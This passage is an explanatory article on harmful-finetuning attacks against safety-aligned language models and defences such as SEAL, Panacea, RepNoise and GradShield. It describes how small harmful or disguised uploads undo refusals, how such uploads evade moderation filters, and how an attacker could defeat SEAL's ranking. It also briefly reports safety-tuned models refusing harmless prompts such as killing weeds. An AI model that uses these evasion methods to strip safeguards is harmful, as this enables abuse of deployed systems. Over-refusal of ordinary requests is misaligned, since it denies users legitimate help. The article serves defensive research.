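# Defences against harmful finetuning by data selection, perturbation and representation noising: SEAL, Panacea and RepNoise

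## How finetuning undoes safety training, and where a defence can act

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns first from a vast body of text and then from a much smaller set of examples of how it should behave. Part of this second stage is safety alignment, in which developers train the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Finetuning trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job, but it can also undo the safety training. Researchers call this harmful finetuning, whether it is deliberate or accidental, and have proposed dozens of defences since 2023. SEAL selects the finetuning data, Panacea changes the model's weights after finetuning, and RepNoise removes harmful information from the model before anyone else can finetune it.

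The simplest form of safety alignment trains a model on example harmful questions to predict a safe answer to each. Companies usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards the answers people prefer. Both methods adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until a refusal becomes the likely reply to a harmful request.

Finetuning adjusts those same weights. Given $m$ examples, each with a request $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$, it looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the current weights $\theta$ that makes the desired answers more probable:

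$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

No term in this sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse, so its refusals survive only if training on the new examples happens not to disrupt them.

### The discovery in 2023

Several research groups reported in October 2023 that the effects of safety training often do not survive finetuning. In the best-known experiments, described in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public finetuning service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Finetuning on ten harmful examples, costing under $0.20, raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%.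 For Llama, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten-example run on Llama updated the weights only five times, whereas the safety training had used thousands or millions of examples.

Qi and colleagues also trained both models for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used collection of harmless general instructions and answers. The share of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting figure differs between the two experiments because they used different standing instructions.) A company with no bad intentions could therefore weaken its model's refusals without noticing.

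The models in those experiments are now old, but newer studies still find the problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, again found that finetuning on purely benign examples can compromise models trained to follow instructions. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, found at least one highly effective attack on each of the 21 open-weight models they tested.

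Some benign datasets seem to damage safety much more than others. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) finetuned models on three ordinary tasks with no harmful examples mixed in, and this did not effectively break the alignment. One of the tasks was SST2, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A plausible reason for the difference is that Alpaca trains a model to comply with requests of every kind, while SST2 trains it to give one of two labels. Training settings matter too, since larger learning rates (bigger steps per update) and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety in the Alpaca experiments.

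### Why so little training is enough

The alignment may be shallow. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RepNoise, cites earlier studies in which safety mechanisms occupied a small proportion of the weights and displaced harmful capabilities without replacing them. If so, the model still contains what it learned about harmful subjects during pretraining, and finetuning only has to uncover it. This would explain how finetuning on ten examples can affect answers to hundreds of requests unlike any of them.

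Measurements during finetuning fit the account fairly well. In the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report two losses for a Llama-2 model that they had aligned themselves. A loss is the average penalty for predicting the given answer badly. The loss on the original refusal examples rose as the finetuning data contained more harmful examples, so the model was forgetting its refusals. The harmful loss, measured on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, is low when the model readily produces such answers. It fell during training on harmful data, even for harmful examples that the model had never seen. Training on SST2 alone raised the harmful loss slightly.

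A third measurement concerns the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Together, the activations that encode a given text form its representation. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and finetuning adds $\tilde{W}$ to that matrix, the output shifts by $\tilde{W}x$, even when $x$ comes from a refusal example that was not used in the finetuning. Vaccine found that this drift and the harmfulness of the model's answers both grew with the proportion of harmful data, and it attributed the harmfulness to the drift. The correlation alone doesn't show that the drift is the cause, and the survey leaves open whether every kind of harmful finetuning produces it.

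These explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem is that the model forgets its refusals, a defender should make them harder to overwrite. If harmful knowledge remains intact in the model after safety training, it makes more sense to remove that knowledge or make it harder to recover. Qi and colleagues also suggest that, with benign data, training a model to be more helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless. In that case, pursuing the customer's own goal would cause some loss of safety.

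### Finetuning services and open-weight models

What a defender can do about any of this depends on who holds the model.

In a finetuning service, a customer uploads data and the provider trains its own model on it. The customer uses the finetuned model through the provider's servers and never receives the weights. The provider can filter the upload, change the training procedure, alter the finished model or decline to deploy it. Under the usual assumptions, described in *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a fraction $p$ of the uploaded examples is harmful, and the provider cannot cleanly separate them from the rest. This fraction is called the harmful ratio. The provider also holds two datasets of its own. The first pairs harmful questions with safe answers, and the second pairs harmful questions with harmful answers. For a test of a defence to be valid, the second dataset must not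 contain the examples that the attacker uploads.

Most customers who upload harmful data probably do so by mistake, because they collected it with the rest of their data without checking it. The survey also considers a customer who uploads it deliberately to get the provider into legal trouble, since the provider's servers would produce the harmful answers. The provider is responsible in either case.

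Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. After release, the developer has no control over the model, and the new owner chooses the data, the length of training and every setting, and can discard any safeguard that runs alongside it. Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise for this situation. They count a defence as successful if an attack would need more training steps than the attacker has the time or computing power to run. This definition depends on the attack budget (how much data, how many steps and how many attempts the attacker can use), so a claim of resistance that leaves it out is hard to interpret.

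Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) argued in a policy brief that finetuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because customers can change a model's behaviour without seeing its weights. The defender's options are still very different for closed and open models.

### Three places to act

Researchers usually sort defences by when they act: before, during or after the finetuning they guard against. (Some also try to filter harmful material out of the very first training data, which is a separate line of work.)

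At the alignment stage, the developer changes the safety training so that the model better withstands later finetuning. Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing under small perturbations to its activations. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a step of harmful finetuning and trains the model so that the step has less effect. TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) also simulates the attack, and aims to keep the loss on harmful data high after it. RepNoise pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise.

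During finetuning, the provider can inspect the customer's data or modify the training. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ranks the customer's examples by how well a model trained on them would still fit a trusted safe dataset, and trains only on the highest-ranked ones. It is also meant for developers whose own datasets are too large to check by hand.

Post-finetuning defences repair the model after finetuning has damaged its safety training. According to the survey, providers do not usually rerun the safety training because it costs too much to repeat for every customer and can reduce the performance the customer paid for. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for a cheaper correction in *Panacea*. They compute a small change to the weights during finetuning and add it at the end, so their method spans the finetuning and post-finetuning stages. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on a later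 defence, notes that a repair at the end gives the provider more control over what it releases, whereas other methods may succeed only under particular finetuning settings.

| Defence | Stage | Data the defender needs | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Finetuning | The finetuning data and a trusted safe dataset | Finetuning services; developers with large unchecked datasets |
| Panacea | Finetuning and post-finetuning | The finetuning data and a harmful dataset | Finetuning services |
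| Vaccine | Alignment | Harmful questions with safe answers | Designed for services; usable before an open release |
| Booster | Alignment | Harmful questions with safe answers, and a harmful dataset | Designed for services; usable before an open release |
| TAR | Alignment | A harmful dataset and a harmless one to preserve general ability | Open-weight models; also services |
| RepNoise | Alignment | A harmful dataset and a harmless one | Open-weight models; also services |

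Hossain and colleagues point out that only alignment-stage defences can remain in a model's weights after someone downloads them. Nobody can make that person run SEAL on their data or add Panacea's correction after finetuning. A developer could use either method in its own finetuning before releasing a model, but this would address only harm in the developer's data, not later training by someone else. Calling a defence "usable before an open release" means only that it is still in the weights when they are released. How long it lasts against a determined owner has to be tested experimentally.

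### What the experiments measure

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, BeaverTails (Ji et al., 2023), which contains questions in 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to violent crime, with both safe and harmful answers. Researchers use its refusals for alignment and its harmful answers for the simulated attack. Many defences also need harmful examples, and these often come from BeaverTails too. Careful researchers keep the defence and attack examples separate, but both come from the same dataset, so the attack looks much like the data the defence was tuned on.

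The dataset also comes with a moderation model, which classifies answers as harmful or harmless. The most common measure in this literature, the harmful score, is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that this model marks as harmful. Liu and colleagues found that finetuning with no special defence gave a harmful score of 15.1% on clean data, 21.0% at a harmful ratio of 0.05 and 27.6% at 0.1. When Huang and colleagues checked the moderation model for their survey, it passed 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones, so differences of a point or two between defences probably deserve little weight. These errors are also one reason a provider cannot rely on such a classifier alone to clean uploads.

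Attack success rate means much the same thing: the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. But the method for judging answers varies between papers. Some use a moderation model, some use a language model as judge, and some search for the wording of a refusal, which would count gibberish as a success because it contains no refusal. Rosati and colleagues instead report the classifier's average output on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 does not mean that half the answers were harmful. Numbers from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even when the measures have the same name.

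The StrongREJECT score is meant to measure whether an answer is useful. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is. A vague or garbled reply to a dangerous question scores low even if the model did not refuse.

The other measure is finetuning accuracy, the model's accuracy on the legitimate task the customer wanted it finetuned for. Common tasks are SST2 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The experiments with Vaccine showed that harmful data barely changes this accuracy, so a customer who checks only accuracy on the task will see nothing wrong.

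A harmfulness score means little without a measure of the model's remaining ability. A defence could reduce the score to zero by wrecking the model. The score can also overstate the danger of an attack. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that produced the highest StrongREJECT score, with no other condition, some models lost most of their ability. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Such a model scores as harmful but may be of little practical help to a criminal. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value. Accuracy on the finetuning task is not a sufficient measure of ability, because a model can still label film reviews correctly after losing many other abilities.

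Most of the defence papers finetune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which makes such experiments affordable. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to a weight matrix $W$, giving $W + BA$. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. At rank 32, the value used in the Panacea experiments, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. An attacker who holds the weights can train all of them, so a defence that resists LoRA may not resist full finetuning.

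### The attacker moves second

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker chooses with knowledge of the defence. Researchers first test most defences against an attack fixed in advance instead. They mix a set proportion of BeaverTails examples into the data for a standard task, train for a set number of steps and report the harmful score.

Real attackers are under no such restriction. The developer of an open-weight model has to commit to one defence $D$ before release. The attacker then picks any attack $a$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$ that their budget allows, and can study $D$ first. If $H(a, D)$ is the harmfulness that results, the figure that matters for safety is

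$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(a, D)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains only attacks that leave the model reasonably capable. A test with one fixed attack supplies a single value of $H$, which can be far below the maximum. The attacker also needs to succeed only once, and failed attempts on a private machine cost computing time and alert nobody. To approximate this, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different training settings for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most harmful result within their limit on lost ability. Most defences looked much weaker under that treatment.

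A finetuning service is better placed because it can also respond to attacks. SEAL, for instance, computes its ranking from the data the customer uploaded, and the provider sees every attempt. But customers can design their data to evade a filter they know about or suspect. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 with ten examples that contained no toxic wording. None of the moderation tools they tested flagged any of the examples, and after finetuning on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 87.3% of the harmful instructions.

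## SEAL: learning which training examples to keep

SEAL scores a training example by how well learning from it fits with learning from data the provider already trusts, whereas the moderation tools that missed Qi and colleagues' ten examples classify text by its wording. Shen and colleagues start from the idea that lowering a model's loss on some finetuning examples raises its loss on examples of safe behaviour, so SEAL tries to find those finetuning examples and leave them out.

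The provider uses a safety-aligned model to train a selector, which is a list of scores, one for each example in the customer's dataset. Finding good scores is the difficult step. The provider then finetunes in the ordinary way on the examples with the highest scores.

### One optimisation inside another

The customer's examples are $z^1, \dots, z^N$, and the trusted safe examples are $z^1_{\text{safe}}, \dots, z^M_{\text{safe}}$. The loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ of a model with weights $\theta$ on example $z$ is averaged over the answer's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so a long answer counts no more than a short one.

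Each customer example has a score $\omega_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive example weights that sum to one:

$$\sigma_i(\omega) = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\omega_j}}$$

With these weights, the model's loss on the customer's data as a whole is

$$L_\omega(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z^j)$$

The best scores solve this problem:

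$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);\, z^i_{\text{safe}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_\omega(\theta)$$

The right-hand part is finetuning with some examples weighted more heavily than others. It produces a model $\theta^*(\omega)$ that depends on the scores. The left-hand part looks for the scores that give this model the lowest loss on the safe dataset.

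Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* (Shen, Xiao and Chen, 2023) traces the field to Stackelberg's 1952 work on game theory, in which a leader chooses first and a follower then makes the best reply. Here the choice of scores is the leader's move, and the finetuned model is the follower's reply. Solving the problem directly would mean finetuning a language model to completion for every set of scores under consideration, which would take too much computation. Older shortcuts need second derivatives of the loss or a record of the whole training run, and both take a great deal of memory when the model has billions of weights.

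SEAL avoids this with a penalty. Instead of requiring $\theta$ to be the exact result of finetuning, it allows any $\theta$ and charges for the shortfall:

$$p(\omega, \theta) = L_\omega(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_\omega(\theta')$$

The penalty is zero when no other model fits the weighted data better, and positive otherwise. The two nested problems then become one, which needs only ordinary gradients:

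$$\min_{\omega,\,\theta}\ (1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell(\theta; z^i_{\text{safe}}) + \gamma\, p(\omega, \theta)$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how strictly $\theta$ must behave like a model finetuned on the customer's data. Shen, Xiao and Chen proved that, under certain conditions on the two losses, solving a penalised problem of this kind approximately solves the original one, but only if the penalty is strong enough. In their example, the original problem is to minimise $y$, where $y$ must also minimise $y^2$, so the only permitted answer is 0. The penalised version minimises $y + \gamma y^2$, and its answer is $-1/(2\gamma)$. This is $-0.05$ when $\gamma = 10$, but $-5$ when $\gamma = 0.1$.

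In the SEAL experiments, $\gamma$ starts at 0 and rises by 0.02 or 0.03 with each pass over the data, for two or three passes, so it never reaches 0.1. Shen and colleagues start low so that the model first settles on the safe data. The theorem gives little assurance that scores found with such a small $\gamma$ solve the problem SEAL was designed to solve, although the numbers from the toy problem don't carry over to a language model and a weak penalty may still produce a useful ranking.

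### The three updates

The full algorithm keeps the list of scores and two copies of the language model, both starting from the aligned model. At each step it draws a safe example $z^i_{\text{safe}}$ and a customer example $z^j$ (in practice, a batch of them) and makes three updates.

The main model takes a step on both examples, with step size $\beta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\Big((1-\gamma)\,\nabla\ell(\theta; z^i_{\text{safe}}) + \gamma\,\sigma_j(\omega)\,\nabla\ell(\theta; z^j)\Big)$$

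The auxiliary model $\hat\theta$ takes a step on the customer's example alone:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta - \beta\,\sigma_j(\omega)\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z^j)$$

The selector then compares the two models' losses on the customer's example and adjusts the scores, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\Big(\ell(\theta; z^j) - \ell(\hat\theta; z^j)\Big)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

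The auxiliary model's loss is used in place of the minimum inside the penalty, since this model approximates the best fit to the weighted data when fitting that data is the only objective. Danskin's theorem simplifies the last update. It shows that one can find how the minimum changes with the scores by holding the minimising model fixed and differentiating only the weights on its losses.

The ranking depends on the difference between the two models' losses. Both models train on the customer's data, but only the main model also trains on the safe data. If the main model predicts an example worse than the auxiliary model does, the most likely reason is that training on the safe data made it worse at that example. An answer that explains how to commit a crime should show such a gap, because the auxiliary model can fit it while the main model is learning to answer differently. The two models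 should do about equally well on a question about the sentiment of a tweet. An example's score falls if the main model's loss on it is higher than the auxiliary model's, and rises if it is lower.

Take a dataset of two examples with scores of 0, so that each has a weight of 0.50. Suppose the algorithm draws the first and finds that the main model's loss on it is 0.8 higher than the auxiliary model's. The gradient of the first example's softmax weight is

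$$\nabla\sigma_1 = \big(\sigma_1(1-\sigma_1),\ -\sigma_1\sigma_2\big) = (0.25,\ -0.25)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the new scores are

$$\omega = (0, 0) - 0.8 \times (0.25,\ -0.25) = (-0.2,\ 0.2)$$

and the new weight of the first example is $e^{-0.2}/(e^{-0.2}+e^{0.2}) \approx 0.40$. The second rises to 0.60 although the algorithm never looked at it in this step. If it then drew the second example and found a gap of 0.8 there too, most of the change would reverse.

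So the size of a gap matters only in comparison with the others. Writing $g_i$ for the gap on example $i$ and averaging over every example the algorithm might draw, the expected change in its score is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\sigma_i\Big(g_i - \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j\, g_j\Big)$$

SEAL lowers an example's score when its gap is larger than the weighted average gap. It ranks examples against each other rather than against a fixed safety standard, and the provider decides how many of the top-ranked examples to keep.

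### Dropping the auxiliary model

A second copy of the language model is expensive, and Shen and colleagues left it out by default in their experiments. They justify this with an assumption: if the model has far more trainable weights than there are examples, some setting of those weights should predict every customer example almost perfectly. The minimum inside the penalty is then close to zero whatever the scores are, and its gradient disappears. The selector's update becomes

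$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\ell(\theta; z^j)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

The ranking now uses the main model's raw loss instead of the gap. This changes what the ranking measures, because a model can predict an example badly for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the example being difficult, oddly phrased or wrong.

Suppose a harmful example has a loss of 2.0 under the main model and 1.2 under the auxiliary model, while a hard but harmless example has a loss of 2.5 under both. The gaps are 0.8 and 0, so the full algorithm lowers the harmful example's score. The memory-saving version uses only the main model's losses, 2.0 and 2.5, so with equal starting weights it lowers the harmless example's score and raises the harmful one's.

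The assumption is also more plausible for full finetuning, which the argument is about, than for LoRA. In the Llama-3 experiment, LoRA trained 6.9 million parameters on about 112,000 examples. That is still about 60 parameters per example, but each example contains many tokens to predict.

With $\gamma$ below 0.1, the main model trains almost entirely on the trusted data. The softmax weights start at about 1/112,000, which reduces the influence of the customer's examples even more unless the code rescales the weights. The ranking therefore probably comes close to sorting the customer's examples by how badly a model trained on the trusted data predicts them.

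The ranked examples that Shen and colleagues published are consistent with this. An answer that goes along with a request to train a dog to attack people appears near the bottom of the Llama-3 ranking, but so do two harmless answers. One correctly gives the location of the European University Association's headquarters in a single sentence. The other is a sound answer to a logic question, and its only oddity is that it calls the user "sweetie". Shen and colleagues describe the bottom of the ranking as a mixture of harmful and low-quality examples. Removing low-quality data may well be useful to a customer, but it isn't a safety measure.

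### The main experiments

Shen and colleagues built a contaminated dataset by combining 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, in which hired workers tried to get a chatbot to give harmful answers. The harmful ratio was about 0.2. A separate set of 112,000 SlimOrca examples served as the trusted safe dataset. SEAL kept 80% of the contaminated data, almost exactly the proportion that came from SlimOrca, but a real provider wouldn't know the right proportion to keep.

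They used LoRA to finetune two aligned models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Merlinite-7B, which is derived from the open-weight model Mistral-7B. GPT-4 then compared each defended model's answers with those of the same model after ordinary finetuning on all the data. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the defended model, so 50 means no difference. The prompts came from HEx-PHI, the collection of harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues introduced; Anthropic HH, a set of conversations about both helpfulness and harmlessness; and held-out SlimOrca examples, which represented the customer's own task.

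SEAL had two serious competitors besides a random 80% of the data. One was DSIR, which Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* to choose pretraining text that resembles a target collection. DSIR counts single words and pairs of adjacent words, sorting them into 10,000 buckets to keep the counts manageable. For each candidate text, it divides the probability of those counts in the target collection by their probability in the raw data, then samples texts in proportion to that ratio. DSIR is fast because it needs no language model, and Xie and colleagues used it to select 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. In the SEAL comparison, the target was the trusted SlimOrca data.

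SafeInstr keeps all the finetuning data and adds a small number of safe answers to harmful requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) proposed the idea in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions from the same Anthropic red-teaming dataset, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as instructions and give safe responses, mostly refusals, and mixed varying numbers of these into 20,000 ordinary training examples. Adding between 500 and 1,000 made the models substantially less harmful, with no clear loss of ability. When all 2,000 were added, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous, like "how do I kill weeds". Bianchi and colleagues were making up for a lack of safety data, though, and their training data contained no deliberately harmful examples. For the SEAL comparison, Shen and colleagues added safety examples equal to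 2–3% of the finetuning data.

The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3, HH | Llama-3, SlimOrca | Llama-3, HEx-PHI | Merlinite, HH | Merlinite, SlimOrca | Merlinite, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 |
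| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 64.9 |

Averaged over the three tests, SEAL beat random selection by 8.5 points on Llama-3 and 9.7 on Merlinite, and beat SafeInstr by about 2 and 4 points. SafeInstr did slightly better than SEAL on harmful instructions for Merlinite and on SlimOrca for Llama-3, and it needs no selector. Combining the two gave the best HEx-PHI result on both models, probably because SEAL removes bad examples and SafeInstr adds good ones.

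Some of these differences are too small to interpret. SafeInstr leads SEAL by 1.4 points on Merlinite, but if the HEx-PHI test used all 330 of Qi and colleagues' instructions, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of almost 3 points from the choice of prompts alone. The random baseline is another reason for caution, because dropping a random fifth of the data raised Merlinite's win rate on HH by 10 points while leaving the proportion of harmful examples unchanged.

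Results were weaker on Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model that Shen and colleagues aligned themselves and then fully finetuned. SEAL had the best average, but random selection scored higher on HEx-PHI (55.5% against 54.5%), and ordinary finetuning scored higher than every other method on the SlimOrca task. Shen and colleagues suggest that a weaker model suffers more when the selector mistakenly discards good examples.

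SEAL made little difference when there was no harmful data to remove. The researchers finetuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary examples from OpenOrca, the larger collection behind SlimOrca, keeping 90% of the 49,900 they started with. They used a similar number of examples from Alpaca as the safe dataset. SEAL's average win rate was 51.5%, against 50.8% for random selection, and random selection again did better on HEx-PHI. This is disappointing for a provider mainly worried about the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues found from finetuning on benign data.

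### Compute, and smaller selector models

SEAL can train its selector with a different model from the one the customer wants finetuned. For the main Merlinite experiment, Shen and colleagues trained the selector with Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights. They also tried Pythia-2.8B. The rankings from both improved Merlinite's safety, so an example that one model fits badly after safe training is often a bad example for another model too.

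The runs below used four NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards. The last two columns give the gain in win rate over ordinary finetuning, in points. The safety figure is an average over HH and HEx-PHI.

| Data kept | Selector training (hours) | Finetuning (hours) | Safety gain | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| SEAL 80%, Phi-3-mini | 20 | 13 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| SEAL 80%, Pythia | 14 | 13 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
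| Random 80% | 0 | 13 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL 20%, Phi-3-mini | 20 | 3 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| SEAL 20%, Pythia | 14 | 3 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| Random 20% | 0 | 3 | 15.2 | 2.9 |

SEAL's best result took 33 hours in total, about twice as long as ordinary finetuning. Shen and colleagues point out that selection has to be done only once, because the chosen examples can be reused in every later finetuning run on the same dataset. This helps a developer who trains many models on one large collection much more than it helps a finetuning service, whose customers upload different datasets. The selector is a list with one score per example, so the provider must train a new one for each dataset.

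### How much a random subset achieves

The bottom row of that table counts most against SEAL. Keeping a random 20% of the data improved safety by 15.2 points, slightly more than either SEAL run at 20%. It took 3 hours and required no selector. About a fifth of the random subset was presumably still harmful.

The likely explanation is the length of training. Shen and colleagues always made three passes over the data, with 64 examples per update, so training on everything takes about 5,250 updates and training on 20% takes about 1,050. With fewer updates, the model moves less from its aligned starting point and loses less of its safety training, whatever the data contains. They also report that SEAL kept Merlinite's safety close to that of the initial model when it selected anywhere from 20% to 80% of the data. At the lower end of that range, shorter training may explain most of the effect.

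At 80%, the case for SEAL is much stronger. The random and SEAL subsets take equally long to train on, and SEAL's safety gain was 11 to 14 points larger than the random subset's, so the ranking clearly carried information about which examples to drop. Compared with finetuning briefly on a random fifth, the extra 30 hours give the provider about 4 more points of safety and 3 more on the customer's task with the better selector model. With Pythia as the selector model, these gains shrink to 0.5 and 1.9 points.

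### Safety or source

The ranking's success at 80% may reflect differences in style rather than harm. The trusted dataset and every benign example in the customer's data came from SlimOrca, while every harmful example came from the red-teaming dataset. A selector that had learned nothing about harm would score almost perfectly if it could tell SlimOrca's style from that of a red-teaming conversation.

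This is an inference from the design that Shen and colleagues don't test. The published rankings give it some support. The bottom of the Merlinite ranking includes a conversation about hurting farm animals, but also two exchanges that look like red-teaming data and contain nothing very harmful. In one, a user asks why Canadians are nicer than Americans and gets a bland reply. In the other, a user asks for something profane and the chatbot only asks what they meant. But the badly ranked examples from the Llama-3 run include some that look like SlimOrca, so source can't be the whole explanation.

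A better test would take the trusted examples from one collection and both the benign and harmful examples from another, so that style could not help separate benign from harmful. The experiment with Alpaca and OpenOrca used different collections but included no harmful data.

The same choice of data makes the task scores hard to interpret. SlimOrca was both the customer's task and the trusted dataset, so the provider already held 112,000 clean examples of the task and could have ignored the customer's upload. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues tested a similar approach with Pythia-1B, comparing training on the safe dataset alone with training on the safe dataset plus the examples SEAL selected. They measured win rates against a model trained on the safe dataset plus all the customer's data. When half of the customer's data was harmful, the safe dataset alone had the higher win rate on HEx-PHI,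 61.3% against 58.5%, while adding SEAL's selection gave the higher win rate on SlimOrca, 55.9% against 52.5%. Even with a good ranking, SEAL let through enough harmful examples to lower safety slightly, in exchange for more useful training data.

SlimOrca's answers are also safe mainly because the questions are ordinary, not because the answers are refusals. The loss that SEAL minimises in these experiments therefore measures how well the model gives normal helpful answers, and only indirectly whether it would refuse a harmful request. Under SEAL's formula, a provider could use refusals as the safe dataset instead, which seems closer to the stated purpose.

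### What a win means

A win rate measures how often GPT-4 prefers one model's answer to another's, not how often a model gives harmful answers. In the example of a win in Shen and colleagues' appendix, a user asks for help breaking into a company's database. The model trained in the ordinary way declines, then mentions that online tutorials teach hacking. The other model declines in one sentence. GPT-4 reasonably prefers the second answer, but neither model gives any instructions.

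A rise from 50% to 69% on HEx-PHI could therefore mean that a model stopped giving dangerous answers, or only that it words its refusals better. In another published comparison, the SEAL-trained model turns down the same request with a long paragraph about the law and responsible disclosure, and language-model judges tend to rate long answers higher. Without a harmful score for each model, nobody can tell how many dangerous answers SEAL prevented, or compare its results with those of defences that report one. The HH test, on which SEAL made its largest gain (with Merlinite), is even less specific because it rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

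### Uploads designed to pass

These experiments used existing harmful conversations, none of them written to get past SEAL, and did not test an attacker who knew how the selector worked. Such an attacker would want harmful data that a model trained on the trusted set predicts well. An adaptive test would have to measure whether such data can still undo a model's refusals.

SEAL only ranks examples relative to one another, so some simple attacks would defeat it. If half of a dataset is harmful and the provider keeps 80%, at least 37.5% of the remaining data is harmful, even with a perfect ranking. If a customer uploads only ten harmful examples, as in the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, SEAL at 80% keeps eight of them. A provider would need some other check to detect an entirely harmful upload.

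SEAL also has to keep or drop each example whole, so it cannot remove a harmful passage from a long, mostly useful answer without losing the rest. *Token-Level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li et al., 2026) reports that filtering individual tokens gives better safety and task performance than existing methods that filter whole examples.

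## Later data filters, and harmful content they miss

Most of the data filters published in 2025 and 2026 are meant to fix at least one of SEAL's drawbacks: the need to guess how much data to drop, the compute needed to train the selector, or the need to keep or remove each example whole.

### GradShield: which way an example pushes the model

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, define an example's harmfulness as the safety the model would gain if the example were left out of the finetuning data:

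$$H(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta^*_{\text{without } z})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Safety}(\theta^*)\big]$$

The averages are over chance events in training, such as the order of the data. Computing $H$ exactly would take a separate finetuning run for every example, but Hu and colleagues prove that for a small step size $\beta$ it is approximately

$$H(z) \approx \beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\, g(\nabla \ell(\theta; z)) \cdot \nabla S(\theta; u)\,\big]$$

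Here $S$ is a differentiable measure of how safely the model responds to a harmful request $u$, and $g$ is the transformation the training algorithm makes to a gradient before applying it. Training on $z$ moves the weights in the direction $-g(\nabla\ell)$, so the product is positive when that movement would lower $S$.

The theorem averages over every state the model passes through during finetuning. GradShield approximates this by computing the product once per example, using the original aligned model and a single harmful request. For $S$ it uses the model's raw score for "I" as the first word of its answer, minus the score for "Sure". Aligned models nearly always start a refusal with "I", and harmful finetuning quickly replaces it with "Sure". The choice of request seems to matter little, since scores from one request correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others.

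The provider doesn't choose in advance how much data to remove. GradShield works as follows:

1. Finetune on the whole upload and run a safety test. If the model passes, release it.
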